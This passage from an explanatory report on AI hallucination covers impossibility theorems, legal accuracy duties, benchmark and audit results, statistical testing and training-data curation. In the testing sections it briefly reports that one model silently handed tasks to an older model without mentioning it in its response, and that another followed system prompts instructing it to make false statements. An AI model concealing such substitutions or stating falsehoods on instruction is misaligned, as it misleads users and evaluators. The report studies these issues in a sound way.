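Both results can be true because an infinite set of inputs can have a tiny total probability. Suppose users ask question 1 half of the time, question 2 a quarter of the time, question 3 an eighth of the time, and so on without end. A model that gets the first 20 questions right and the rest wrong makes infinitely many errors, but users encounter one only about once in a million questions. If the model gets the first 40 right, a service that uses it to answer a million questions a day will make a mistake about once in 3,000 years.

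"Enough" training examples may be far more than anyone could collect, though. With 26 letters and a space, there are more than 10<sup>71</sup> possible inputs of 50 characters. Nearly all are gibberish, but there are still too many sensible ones to collect. Suzuki and colleagues conclude that real systems hallucinate because of their data or algorithms, not because of the diagonal argument. That seems right, and it makes gaps in the data a more important problem than the diagonal argument.

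### Facts that appear only once

*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) calculates how many errors result from those gaps. It considers arbitrary facts, which nobody can work out from other facts, such as a person's birthday or phone number, or that a particular woman had a tuna sandwich for lunch last Tuesday. The fact that 17 is less than 252,395 is not arbitrary, because a model can learn the rule for comparing numbers.

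Their theorem concerns calibrated models. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days for which she forecasts a 30% chance of rain. A language model is calibrated if the claims it generates with a given probability appear in real text with that same probability, on average. Base models tend to be well calibrated because their training rewards accurate prediction. OpenAI found that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning, a form of post-training, and less well calibrated afterwards.

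Most of the theorem's assumptions make it easier for the model to avoid falsehoods. The training text contains no falsehoods, each document states at most one fact, and no user misleads the model with an odd prompt. The result depends mainly on two further assumptions. Plausible false claims must vastly outnumber true ones, and all claims missing from the training data must be equally likely to be true, so that the model cannot tell which are true.

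The proof begins with an estimate of how much is missing from the training data, using a method that goes back to Turing. If a birdwatcher has recorded 1,000 birds, and 200 of them are the only one of their species in her notebook, she can expect about 20% of the next birds she sees to belong to species she hasn't recorded. In the same way, the share of training facts that appear exactly once is an estimate of the share of facts in new text that are missing from the training data.

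A calibrated model must give these unseen claims about as much total probability as real text does. If it gave them none, it would treat a fifth of the facts in new text as impossible, and so be badly calibrated. But the model cannot tell the true unseen claims from the false ones, which are far more numerous, so nearly all of this probability goes to falsehoods. With a probability of at least 99%, therefore:

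hallucination rate ≥ share of facts seen once − miscalibration − 300 × (facts ÷ possible falsehoods) − 7/√n

Here n is the number of training documents. With 100 million documents, the last term is 0.0007, and the term before it is also tiny if there are enough falsehoods.

Kalai and Vempala warn against concluding that hallucination is inevitable. Their theorem gives no reason for a model to make mistakes in arithmetic or about facts that appear many times in its training data, so it does not explain some of the best-known failures. In 2023, for example, a US court fined lawyers $5,000 for submitting research that cited cases invented by a model. Published judgments, like books and articles, are usually mentioned in several places, so a model that invents one probably has some other fault, such as too little capacity to store them all.

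### Why generating is harder than judging

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai and colleagues extend the result to other kinds of error and to models that receive prompts and can answer "I don't know". They prove that generating valid text is at least as hard as judging whether a text is valid.

The proof turns the model into a judge. Let V be the set of valid texts and E the set of plausible errors, with |V| and |E| for the number in each. The judge faces a test in which half the texts are valid ones from the training distribution and half are random members of E. It accepts a text if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, and otherwise rejects it. Then:

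err ≥ 2 × err<sub>iiv</sub> − |V|/|E| − δ

- err is the probability that the model generates an error.
- err<sub>iiv</sub> is the share of the judge's verdicts that are wrong ("iiv" stands for "Is it valid?").
- |V|/|E| is the ratio of valid texts to plausible errors, which is small when there are many ways to be wrong.
- δ measures miscalibration. It is the gap between the share of real text that the judge would accept and the share of the model's own output that it would accept.

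The judge can make two kinds of mistake. If it accepts an error, the model generates that error with a probability above 1/|E|. If it rejects valid texts, some real text falls below the cut-off, and because the model is nearly calibrated, about the same share of its own output does too. Little of that output can be valid, since there are only |V| valid texts and each one below the cut-off has a probability of at most 1/|E|. The rest must be errors. The factor of 2 arises because valid texts and errors each make up half of the test.

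Suppose the judge is wrong about 10% of the texts, there are 2 valid answers for every 364 errors, and δ is 0.01. The model must then generate errors at least 18% of the time (20% minus 0.5% minus 1%). After ordinary training on text, δ is usually small. If it weren't, training could improve the model's predictions just by scaling the probabilities of all the accepted texts up or down.

The inequality does not determine how large err<sub>iiv</sub> must be, and for many tasks a better model can reduce it. DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten separate trials in 2025 when asked how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK". DeepSeek-R1, a model from the same company that generates intermediate reasoning, spelled the word out and correctly counted one. But reasoning cannot supply facts that a model has no way to work out, such as a stranger's birthday.

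### A worked example with birthdays

Suppose the training data contain 100 million statements of people's birthdays, and 20 million of these are the only mention of that person's birthday. The single-appearance rate, sr, is 20%. For arbitrary facts such as these, Kalai and colleagues prove that, with a probability of at least 99%:

err ≥ sr − 2/364 − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

N is the number of training examples, here 100 million. The second term is about 0.5% and the third about 1.5%, so a perfectly calibrated base model will state a false date in reply to at least 18% of questions about birthdays. An efficient algorithm can provably produce a calibrated model with an error rate of at most 20.1% in this case, so the minimum error rate for calibrated models is close to the single-appearance rate.

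The model may have memorised the birthdays of all 20 million people whose birthdays appear only once in the data. Like the birdwatcher's single sightings, these single appearances provide an estimate of how many future questions will be about people who are missing from the data. A guess at such a person's birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of being right.

The 20% error rate is also an average over questions that cover people in the same proportions as the training text, where Einstein's birthday appears much more often than a village teacher's. A model could be right about nearly every celebrity and wrong about nearly every private individual. If private individuals make up a larger share of users' questions than of the training text, the error rate will be higher than 20%.

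A base model could avoid these errors by abstaining, but the text it is trained on rarely does so. An obituary that mentions a date of birth gives the date rather than saying that the writer doesn't know it. Post-training can make the model abstain when asked about obscure people. The model is then no longer calibrated to its training text, so δ is large and the inequality no longer implies that it must make errors. Kalai and colleagues therefore call hallucinations "inevitable only for base models". Many models still guess after post-training, partly because common tests give no credit for "I don't know".

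### New statements and limited memory

Giving up calibration does not help unless the model also stops making claims that go beyond its data. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, study how much probability a model gives to statements absent from its training data, which they call innovation. Under assumptions like Kalai and Vempala's, everything in the training data is true, so a model that hallucinates must innovate. They prove that, with high probability, a model that innovates also hallucinates, whether or not it is calibrated. More training data does not eliminate the errors as long as the model keeps innovating.

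Their framework defines truth only by the source of the data. If the source is Wikipedia, any statement absent from Wikipedia counts as a hallucination, even a correct one. They also assume that all unseen statements are equally likely to be facts, which rules out inferring some of them by reasoning. But a model that correctly adds 14,159 and 26,535 may well generate a true sentence that was not in its training data. The theorem is therefore persuasive for birthdays and phone numbers but not for arithmetic.

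To avoid falsehoods by abstaining on everything outside its training data, a model has to store enough information to recognise what was in the data. Guo and Li (2026), in *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality*, analyse how much memory this takes. They make the task easier by assuming that the training data are perfect, every claim outside them counts as false, and the model may abstain. The model only has to give each claim a confidence score, high for facts and low for everything else.

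The minimum memory per fact provably depends on how different the scores for facts and non-facts must be, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two score distributions. A model that must accept every fact and may wrongly accept a share ε of non-facts needs log<sub>2</sub>(1/ε) bits per fact when facts are very rare among plausible claims.

Suppose a million of a trillion possible serial numbers are valid. With about 10 bits of memory for each valid number, a program can recognise all of them while wrongly accepting one invalid number in a thousand, or about a billion in total. Excluding every invalid number would take about 21 bits for each valid one. If memory is limited, the best strategy under the usual training loss is to accept all the facts and give some falsehoods the same high confidence, rather than reject more true claims. Guo and Li found the same pattern in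 small models trained on random strings and in larger ones fine-tuned on the ISBNs of real books.

This is a more serious problem for abstention than anything in the diagonal argument, because it also applies to post-trained models. Raising the confidence a model needs before it answers removes some true claims as well as some false ones. The limit forces tradeoffs but does not make accuracy impossible. A developer can devote more of the model's capacity to the facts that matter, or keep those facts in an external database, where the model's memory no longer limits accuracy.

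### An open world

Bowen Xu (2025), in *Hallucination is Inevitable for LLMs with the Open World Assumption*, rejects the diagonal proof but reaches the same conclusion in another way. (He is not the Xu of the diagonal argument.) He points out that real inputs have a limited length, so a training set could in principle contain them all. He also objects that "I don't know" should not count as an error. He agrees with Suzuki and colleagues that developers can largely prevent hallucinations as long as future questions resemble the training data.

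Xu argues that in an open world, nothing guarantees that new cases will resemble past ones. He borrows Bertrand Russell's example of a turkey that is fed at the same time every day and expects to be fed again on the day it is slaughtered. Xu distinguishes false memorisation, where a model contradicts its own training data, from false generalisation, where it extends a pattern to a case that doesn't fit. Developers can correct the first because the training data are finite, but he argues that the second is inevitable. A separate model that detects errors would not solve the problem, since it would also have to generalise to new cases.

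This is a philosophical argument, supported by the "no free lunch" theorem, which shows that no learning method is best for every possible distribution of problems. Its assumption that the future may differ from the past is hard to dispute, but the argument rules out only a guarantee that a model will never state a falsehood. It rules out the same guarantee for human experts and encyclopaedias. It does not imply any particular error rate, which might be one in ten or one in ten billion.

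Xu's case against abstention is weaker. He objects that a system restricted to its records couldn't double 1, even if it had learned that 1 + 1 = 2 and that doubling a number means adding it to itself. That is a good reason not to want such a system, but it doesn't show that the system would state falsehoods. A model might also calculate where it has a reliable rule and abstain when asked for a birthday it has never seen.

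### Karpowicz's auction of ideas

Karpowicz (2025), in *On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models*, uses auction theory. He imagines that components of a model, such as its attention heads (parts that select which earlier words to draw on), each hold some knowledge and bid to influence the answer. Ideally, the process would have four properties:

- Truthfulness: each component does best by reporting its knowledge honestly, whatever the others report.
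- Conservation: the charges and credits that the components receive for their contributions add up to zero.
- Participation: no component with relevant knowledge loses by taking part.
- Optimality: the process selects the best answer that the available knowledge supports.

He proves that no process can have all four when the components' knowledge is "contested", which roughly means that they all hold the same relevant fact. By a known result in economics, truthfulness and optimality together almost fully determine the charges. Each component's charge can still include an added amount, but only one that does not depend on that component's own report. With two components, the added amounts sum to a(y) + b(x), where x is the first component's report and y the second's. Conservation requires this sum to cancel the rest of the total charges. If both components hold the same fact, the rest includes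 a term that depends on x and y jointly, such as x × y, which no sum of this form can cancel.

The mathematics is sound, but the assumptions are far removed from a chatbot that gives a wrong date, since attention heads do not have preferences or receive payments. The proof requires honesty to be each component's best strategy whatever the others do, and Karpowicz notes that the account can balance if honesty need only be best on average. It can also balance if one of the possible answers expresses the whole relevant truth, as "Canberra" seems to do for the question "What is the capital of Australia?"

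Conservation is the property users would miss least. Karpowicz sees it as a safeguard against confidence that the model's knowledge does not support, but an answer can violate it and still be true. He says the theorem "asserts nothing unconditional about every LLM or every query" and does not prove that any output is false. A provider could therefore give up conservation without breaking any accuracy rule, since those rules apply to the system's answers and not to how credit for them is divided among its components.

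### Systems that make no false statements

The simplest way to build a language model that never states a falsehood is to make it decline every question. Nobody would pay for such a system, and it would fail the refusal test in China's national standard.

Kalai and colleagues describe a more useful one. It answers using a calculator and a database of fixed questions and answers, such as "What is the chemical symbol for gold?", and replies "I don't know" to everything else. If the entries are correct and the calculator works, it never states a falsehood. It is badly calibrated as a model of ordinary text, so their inequality does not apply. But somebody has to update the entries when facts change, and the guarantee covers only questions that match an entry exactly. If a language model matches users' own wording to the entries, errors can return. For example, a trader who asks for "the symbol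 for gold" may want XAU, the metal's currency code, rather than Au.

For systems between these and a general chatbot, the question is how much they can answer without ever being wrong. Imamura proves a limit for formal mathematics. In a standard theory of arithmetic with addition and multiplication, some statements are provable, some are refutable and some are neither. No program that always finishes can answer "yes" to every provable statement and "no" to every refutable one, even if it may abstain on statements that are neither. If the theory includes only addition, a program can do this. The theorem concerns the worst case and gives no estimate of how often real systems err. It also does not prevent a program from correctly answering any finite list of questions, such as those about every capital city and every Nobel prize winner.

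### Which legal duties the theorems affect

The theorems matter most for a duty of result that covers every answer a general chatbot gives. China's draft contained such a duty, and so does the American procurement memorandum if an agency reads "shall be truthful" literally. The statistical results show that a provider cannot meet this duty with a calibrated base model that answers questions about obscure facts. A system that answers very few questions could meet it, but the memorandum is for agencies that want to buy a useful product.

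The strict reading of the GDPR, under which any false statement about a person is a breach, is harder to judge. A base model is likely to be wrong about private individuals, who appear once in the training data or not at all. But a provider that pleads impossibility has a weak case, even apart from the European regulators' view that technical impossibility is no excuse. None of the theorems implies that a system must state a birthday or a criminal record that it has no source for. The provider could have made the system abstain, although it would then also have withheld some correct answers. The unsettled legal question is how many correct answers a provider must give up to avoid a false one.

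A duty to meet a given accuracy rate is compatible with all of these results, provided the rate is realistic. For example, if a provider used the base model from the birthday example in a high-risk system, without abstention or retrieval, it could not truthfully declare 95% accuracy on birthdays under Article 15 of the EU AI Act, but it might well be able to do so for capital cities.

None of the theorems rules out a duty to make an effort, such as the one in China's final measures. The proofs also help to identify suitable measures. For arbitrary facts, a provider can have the model abstain or consult an external source, and for letter counting it can use a better model. A provider would find it hard to defend its chatbot's arithmetic mistakes as mathematically unavoidable. None of the theorems deals with discrimination, which has separate impossibility results.

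## How often do current systems get facts wrong, and can testing prove that they comply?

The theorems about language models don't give the error rate of any particular chatbot, so it has to be measured. As of late 2026, the top-scoring model on a difficult test of factual recall answers 79% of the questions correctly and about 12% wrongly. Auditors who asked chatbots about elections that year found errors in 12% to 36% of the answers, depending partly on what they counted as an error. Tests like these can show that a system's error rate is below a set limit, but not that it never states a falsehood.

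### How a factual benchmark works

A benchmark is a standard test given to many models. For a factual benchmark, researchers write questions with one short answer, such as "When did Bob Marley's home become a museum?", and record a reference answer (11 May 1986) from a source they trust. The model answers each question, often without web search, and a grader, usually another language model, compares the reply with the reference answer. Simple text matching would not work, because "1986" and "on the fifth anniversary of his death" can both be right.

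The grader marks each reply as correct, wrong or an abstention. (Some benchmarks also have a category for partly correct replies.) Accuracy alone treats "I don't know" the same as a false date, so the separate counts matter. Suppose two models take a test of 1,000 questions:

| Result | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 700 | 600 |
| Wrong | 300 | 50 |
| Abstained | 0 | 350 |
| Accuracy (correct ÷ all questions) | 70% | 60% |
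| Net score (% correct − % wrong) | 40 | 55 |
| Hallucination rate (wrong ÷ all not correct) | 100% | 12.5% |
| Wrong share of the answers given | 30% | 7.7% |

Model A is more accurate, but it makes six times as many false statements. The hallucination rate in the table is how often a model gives a wrong answer when it fails to give the right one, as defined by Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. Under a law that prohibits false statements, the number of wrong answers matters most, however many correct ones the model also gives.

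### Scores in late 2026

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* tests recall in business, law, health, the humanities, science and software engineering. The company revised the test in October 2026 and removed questions that had become too easy. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 has both the best accuracy, 79%, and the best net score, 67, which is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. These scores imply that it gets about 12% of the questions wrong and abstains or answers partially on the other 9%. When Fable 5.2 does not give the correct answer, it gives a wrong one more than half the time.

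Google's Gemini 4 models have the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%, so they cannot be wrong on more than 4% of all the questions. But they also give fewer correct answers. Their net scores are no higher than 64, so their accuracy can't be much above 65%. A provider that wants to make as few false statements as possible should therefore choose Gemini 4 over the top-ranked model. The hallucination rate is a poor guide by itself, though, since the next-lowest rate, 8%, belongs to LFM3-1.7B, a tiny model that presumably declines most of the questions.

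Models have improved quickly on this test. The best net score was 4.8 when the company introduced the test, 33 in Artificial Analysis' spring 2026 ranking and 44 in its ranking from about September. The October revision lowered most models' scores, so the rise to 67 understates the progress.

A newer model does not always make fewer false statements. According to *Behold Mythos!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, Claude Fable 5 ranked first for accuracy but 15th for avoiding hallucination. Anthropic reports that its Mythos 5.1 model abstains less often than Mythos 5 and gives more correct and more incorrect answers. Its net score is slightly lower. Under a duty to reduce falsehoods, the newer model is slightly worse, even though it gives more correct answers.

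### Figures from the developers

Developers publish their own results in system cards, documents that describe a model's tests and risks. Anthropic's April 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview includes separate tests for invented facts, errors in different languages and questions with a false premise. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of those tests, reports that the model answered 60.1% of Anthropic's hardest factual questions correctly and was unsure about 12.9%, which leaves 27% wrong. The earlier Claude Opus 4.6 answered 41% correctly.

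OpenAI reported a much lower figure for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, but changed it twice. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, compared archived copies of the launch announcement. The first copies gave a hallucination rate of 4.2%. A few hours later the announcement gave 2%, and by the next evening it gave 4.2% again. The figure for an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, went from 12.2% to 9.4% and back.

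OpenAI told Forlini that most evaluations have "noise within a few percentage points", depending on the exact version of the model and the test run. Noise of that size would hardly matter for a score of 80%, but it is about as large as the 4.2% itself. Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, complained that the system card did not give the number of test questions. If there were 500, chance alone would give a range of roughly 2.8% to 6.3%. With 50,000, the range would be 4.0% to 4.4%.

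The 4.2% also can't be compared with Fable 5.2's 12%, because the two companies used different questions. A regulator who received both figures could not tell from them which model was more truthful.

### News, voting and search

Audits test products on questions that people might ask. In *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, examined the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. In May and June 2025, 22 broadcasters in 18 countries asked all four the same 30 news questions, in 14 languages. Journalists rated 2,709 responses for accuracy, sourcing, context, editorialising, and the separation of fact from opinion.

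Significant problems appeared in 45% of the responses. Sourcing problems were the most common, at 31%, followed by accuracy problems at 20% and missing context at 14%. According to the EBU, the accuracy problems included invented details and outdated information. Gemini had a significant problem in 76% of its responses, mostly because of its sourcing, while the other three systems had one in 30% to 37% of theirs. In one reply, Gemini presented a joke from a satirical radio programme as news and linked it to an unrelated newspaper video.

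The prompts asked the assistants to use the broadcaster's own material where possible, which probably gave them more chances to misattribute something. The journalists worked for the organisations being misquoted, so they were well qualified to spot errors but had a stake in the findings. The results are also out of date. The share of responses with significant problems had already fallen from 51% in a BBC study published a few months earlier to 37% in the BBC's part of this one.

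Voting rules are a harder test in one respect, because they vary between states and change between elections. De la Fuente, Read and Benzoni (2026), in *Chatbots and the Ballot Box*, asked six models about voting in ten US states in June 2026. Each model, which could search the web, was asked 15 ordinary questions and five leading ones per state in both English and Spanish, for a total of 2,400 responses. Analysts compared the answers to the ordinary questions with reference answers based on official sources.

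In English, 6% of the answers to these questions were inaccurate and another 6% were outdated. Meta's Muse Spark twice gave the date of the November election as the 4th instead of the 3rd. Overall, only 71% of the answers were both accurate and complete, ranging from 61% for Muse Spark to 89% for GPT-5.5. In Spanish, only 55% were accurate and complete, and 18% were inaccurate or outdated.

De la Fuente and her colleagues deliberately chose states with recent changes or disputes, so the national error rate may be lower. They also asked each question only once. With 150 ordinary questions per model in each language, the difference between GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, which scored 84% in English, could easily be due to chance. The 28-point difference between GPT-5.5 and Muse Spark is too large to be due to chance, but the researchers had to test Muse Spark by hand through Meta's chatbot, while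 they tested the others through developer interfaces.

Another audit reported a much higher error rate. According to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026), researchers at Forum AI asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok more than 3,100 questions on news topics. Nearly 36% of the answers about elections contained at least one factual error. When the researchers also assessed bias and the choice of sources, 90% failed.

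### Where the 91% for Google comes from

Google's AI Overviews, the generated summaries above its search results, are often said to be 91% accurate. The figure comes from an analysis that Oumi, an AI start-up, did at the request of the New York Times. The newspaper published it in *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?* (2026), which the Miami Herald reprinted. Oumi used 4,326 searches from SimpleQA, OpenAI's benchmark of short factual questions. The overviews were accurate 85% of the time in October 2025 and 91% in February 2026, after Google had moved from Gemini 2 to Gemini 3.

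*Oumi's Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy* (Webb, 2026), the company's own account, bases the 91% on 1,609 overviews. Oumi assessed only overviews whose cited passages it could find on the linked pages. Of these, 1,472 gave the correct answer, but only 630, or 39% of the total, were both correct and fully supported by those passages. The 91% covers only the answer to the question, so an overview could give the right year for the museum, add a false detail about the building, and still count as correct.

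The newspaper also reported that the share of correct answers that lacked full support rose from 37% to 56% after the upgrade. Webb gives the same two numbers, but as shares of all the overviews, not only the correct ones, and only for the 158 searches that Oumi could compare across both versions. Those figures do show an increase, but in a small sample.

The article's most alarming figure, that Google gives tens of millions of wrong answers an hour, comes from applying the 9% error rate to more than 5 trillion searches a year. The assumptions are that every search produces an overview and that ordinary searches are as hard as SimpleQA's questions. The first is false, since Oumi had to retry searches that produced no overview. Google disputes the second, and is probably right that few people search for the sort of trivia in SimpleQA.

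### Why benchmark scores and audits differ

The results differ so widely partly because the testers counted different things. A benchmark grader checks one fact, while the broadcasters' journalists assessed the whole answer. Longer answers contain more claims that could be wrong. The overviews in Oumi's study contained about three claims each. If each claim independently had a 97% chance of being true, all three would be true about 91% of the time.

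The questions differ too. Benchmark makers prefer facts that stay the same, so that the reference answers remain valid. News changes, and 47% of the assistants' responses about the death toll of an earthquake in Myanmar had significant problems other than sourcing, compared with 9% of their responses about the number of countries hosting the 2026 World Cup. However, benchmark makers also choose obscure facts, because questions that every model can answer don't help to rank the models.

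Benchmarks often test a model without its search tools. Google found that Gemini 3 alone gave incorrect information 28% of the time, while AI Overviews had a 9% error rate in Oumi's test, which the Times considered comparable. The difference suggests that search helps a lot. But a good score without search doesn't prove that the product will cite its sources correctly or give the new date when a deadline has changed.

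None of these figures is a general error rate for AI, or even for one chatbot. A provider that has to declare a system's accuracy under Article 15 of the EU AI Act should test the whole system on the kind of question it is sold to answer.

### What a clean test proves

Suppose a system answers every question in a test correctly. Its true error rate could still be above zero, because the wrong answers may simply not have come up. If each answer has a probability p of being wrong, independently of the others, the probability of n correct answers in a row is (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this probability 5%:

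(1 − p)<sup>n</sup> = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

If a model answers 2,000 test questions without a mistake, the upper bound on its error rate is 3/2,000, or 1.5 wrong answers per thousand. At any higher error rate, the model would have had less than a 5% chance of making no mistakes. A service that answers a million questions a day could pass this test and still give 1,500 wrong answers daily. A single wrong answer in the 2,000 raises the bound to about 2.4 per thousand. To lower the bound to one in ten thousand, the tester would need 30,000 questions without a mistake.

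No finite test can prove compliance with a duty that covers every answer, such as the one in China's 2023 draft, but one documented falsehood proves a breach. Tests for discrimination can likewise prove a breach but not compliance.

A duty to reach a given rate, such as the 90% in China's national standard, is much easier to test. Suppose a provider declares that its system is 95% accurate. If the system answers 950 of 1,000 test questions correctly, its true accuracy probably lies between 93.5% and 96.2%. To show with 95% confidence that the true figure is above 95%, the system would need to answer about 962 of the 1,000 correctly. Disproving the claim may take fewer questions, since 80 correct answers in a random sample of 100 would be strong evidence against it.

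The calculation assumes that the questions are independent. If a tester asks about 200 facts in ten wordings each, the 2,000 answers may contain little more information than 200 would, and the upper bound on the error rate could be close to 1.5%. The questions must also be a random sample of those that users ask, so a test in English that finds no errors doesn't establish a bound for Spanish.

The provider also must not choose its best run. A system with an error rate of 1.5 per thousand has a 5% chance of answering 2,000 questions without a mistake. If the provider runs the test up to 20 times, with new questions each time, it has a 64% chance of at least one clean run to show the regulator. Some researchers suspect that AI companies do something similar with benchmarks, rerunning them under different conditions until the scores look good. A regulator can prevent this by fixing the number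 of runs in advance and requiring the provider to report all of them.

### Errors in the test itself

Reference answers can be wrong, and if 3% of them are, a system that is always right will score only 97%. Google objected to Oumi's study partly because SimpleQA contains errors. It prefers SimpleQA Verified, its own subset of about a quarter of the questions, for which the answers have been checked. Webb replies that Gemini models' scores on the two sets differ by no more than about three percentage points. That is a fair defence of the 91% as a rough estimate, but a three-point difference would matter a great deal to a provider trying to prove 99% accuracy.

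The grader also makes mistakes. In a test by Monperrus (2026), who asked 29 models about his own life, the best AI judges reached an F1 score of 0.93 at spotting errors he had already identified. (F1 combines the share of errors that a judge finds with the share of the answers it flags that are wrong, and a perfect judge scores 1.) This is good enough to compare weak models with strong ones, but less useful when errors are rare. Suppose a system gives 10 wrong answers in 1,000, and the grader catches nine of them but also rejects 2% of the correct answers. It will flag about 29 answers, of which about 20 are correct.

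A lenient grader causes the opposite problem. If it misses half of the wrong answers, the true error rate could be as high as 3 per thousand, instead of 1.5, after a run of 2,000 questions with no detected errors. Checking the grader by hand requires a large sample. Oumi checked its support-judging model on 25 accurate overviews and found no false positives. At about three claims each, that is roughly 75 claims, so by the same 3/n rule, the false positive rate could still be as high as about 4%.

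A model may also have seen the questions in training, in which case it could repeat the reference answers without doing equally well on similar questions. To check for this, Artificial Analysis compared 86 models' scores on its published and private questions. On average, net scores were only 0.2 points lower on the published questions. This is strong evidence against widespread memorisation, although the average could hide an exception.

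The hardest testing problem to fix is that products keep changing. While States United was collecting answers about voting for *AI and Elections* in early 2026, Google's AI search began to return only links for many of the questions. An error rate measured in January would have been out of date by February. Even a developer can test the wrong configuration. On 22 September 2026, OpenAI corrected GPT-6 Astra's scores on HealthBench, a test of health conversations, because it had set up the earlier evaluation incorrectly.

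It isn't always clear which model produced a test result. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, also from DeepLearning.AI, reports that Fable 5 handed some science tasks to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, partway through. The switch was recorded in a separate log but not mentioned in the response. Artificial Analysis lists its Fable 5.2 results with a "default fallback", so the 79% may also include another model's answers. Such a score is acceptable if customers get the same combination of models.

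Deployers can also change the result. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 was more willing than other recent Claude models to follow system prompts that told it to make false statements, if the harm seemed low. A provider's test with a neutral system prompt will not show how the model behaves when a shop instructs its chatbot to call every product a bestseller. A test result is therefore evidence about one version of a model, with one set of instructions, on one date. The provider or deployer should repeat the test after any substantial change.

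### Correct answers that mislead

*Beyond Accuracy* (Li, Yi and Chen, 2025) argues that even a model with a perfect accuracy score can mislead readers, because accuracy usually means agreement with a set of reference answers. An answer can agree with them and still oversimplify a complicated question, present one side of a dispute as the consensus, or flatter the user. Li, Yi and Chen count all of these as forms of hallucination, which stretches the word well beyond false statements.

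Li, Yi and Chen also make a stronger claim, which they call the accuracy paradox. As systems become more accurate, users trust them more and check them less. The remaining errors and distortions then do more damage, so a law that requires only higher accuracy may make people worse off. They do not oppose improving accuracy, but they want regulators to also require things like honest expressions of uncertainty and ways for users to see how an answer was produced.

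The audits support the first claim. In the voting study, 16% of the English answers to ordinary questions were correct but left out something that could cause someone to lose their vote, such as a deadline or a required step. The broadcasters found significant problems with context in 14% of responses. More than half of Google's overviews contained the right answer alongside at least one claim that the cited passages did not support. A grader that looked only for the reference answer would have missed all of these failures. But the auditors found and counted them, so the problem is more with narrow tests than with measurement itself.

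The evidence for the paradox is much weaker. In separate BBC research, just over a third of UK adults said they completely trusted AI to summarise information accurately, which is more trust than the 2025 results justified. This shows that people trust unreliable systems, but it doesn't show that they would be worse off with reliable ones. In a test by the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), people who looked up political issues with a chatbot became better informed, by about as much as people who used a search engine.

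Simple arithmetic also makes the paradox unlikely. Suppose a system is wrong 10% of the time, and users check half of its answers and catch every error in those they check. They then believe 5 false answers in every 100. If the error rate falls to 1% and they stop checking altogether, they believe only 1. They would end up with more false beliefs only if they had been catching over 90% of the errors before, which is implausible for people who ask a chatbot because they don't know the answer. The paradox could still hold if people began to use the more accurate system for riskier decisions, such as what dose of a drug to take, because one undetected error could then do more harm than five wrong answers to trivia questions.

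## What does cleaning the training data achieve?

A provider whose model fails a test for accuracy or discrimination can try to improve the training data through curation, which means choosing, removing, correcting or rebalancing text. Curation can make models better at answering questions and less likely to generate insults. But the filters that can process a whole web crawl do not check whether a page is true, and many remove a larger share of the text written by minorities than of other text.

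### From web crawl to training set

Most developers start with Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and discard much of it. One well-documented example is C4, a collection that Google researchers built from the April 2019 crawl. Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, counted what remained after each stage:

| Stage | Documents | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| English pages in the crawl | 1.1 billion | 1.4 trillion |
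| After removing duplicates and badly formed text | 395 million | 198 billion |
| After removing pages that contain a blocked word | 365 million | 156 billion |

Simple rules did most of the cleaning. Software dropped lines with fewer than three words or no closing punctuation, pages with fewer than five sentences, and pages that a language detector rated less than 99% likely to be in English. A computer can apply such rules to any amount of text. Blocklists of words or web addresses are just as easy to use. The list of adult sites in *Towards a Cleaner Document-Oriented Multilingual Crawled Corpus* (2022) has about 3.7 million entries.

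Developers can also use only sources they trust, as the developers of the early language model BERT did with Wikipedia and a collection of books, but this excludes a lot of useful text. In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) trained 28 models with 1.5 billion parameters each on differently curated data. Leaving out Common Crawl, which made up 27% of the text, lowered the average score on question-answering tests by 4.8%, while leaving out Wikipedia, which made up 2%, lowered it by 0.3%.

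Developers judge the content of a page with a quality classifier, a small model trained to score text. *DataComp-LM* (2024) describes a method in which the classifier learns to distinguish reference text, such as Wikipedia, from ordinary web pages. It then scores every page in the crawl, and the developers keep the pages with the highest scores. A newer method uses a large language model to grade a sample of pages first. *Tahakom LLM Guidelines and Recipes* (2025) describes a project to build an Arabic model, in which a model with 72 billion parameters graded 100,000 web pages from 0 to 5 for educational value. The developers used the grades to train a classifier that was small enough to run on the rest.

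Fact-checking does not scale in this way. The 15 trillion tokens behind Llama 3.1 are roughly 11 trillion words. A person reading 250 words a minute for 2,000 hours a year would need more than 350,000 years to read them, without looking anything up. Checking a sample is feasible, but it only estimates how common falsehoods are. If 1% of a billion pages contain a falsehood, a reviewer who checks 4,000 pages will find about 40 of the ten million bad ones. A language model could process every page, but it would need a reliable source to compare each claim with, and many claims on the web have no such source. People can realistically check only the much smaller sets of examples that developers use in post-training.

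### Why quality filters do not find falsehoods

Quality filters improve accuracy. When Longpre and colleagues removed the lowest-scoring 9% of C4, average scores on question-answering tests rose by 2.5%, even though the model had less text to learn from. However, scores on questions about books fell.

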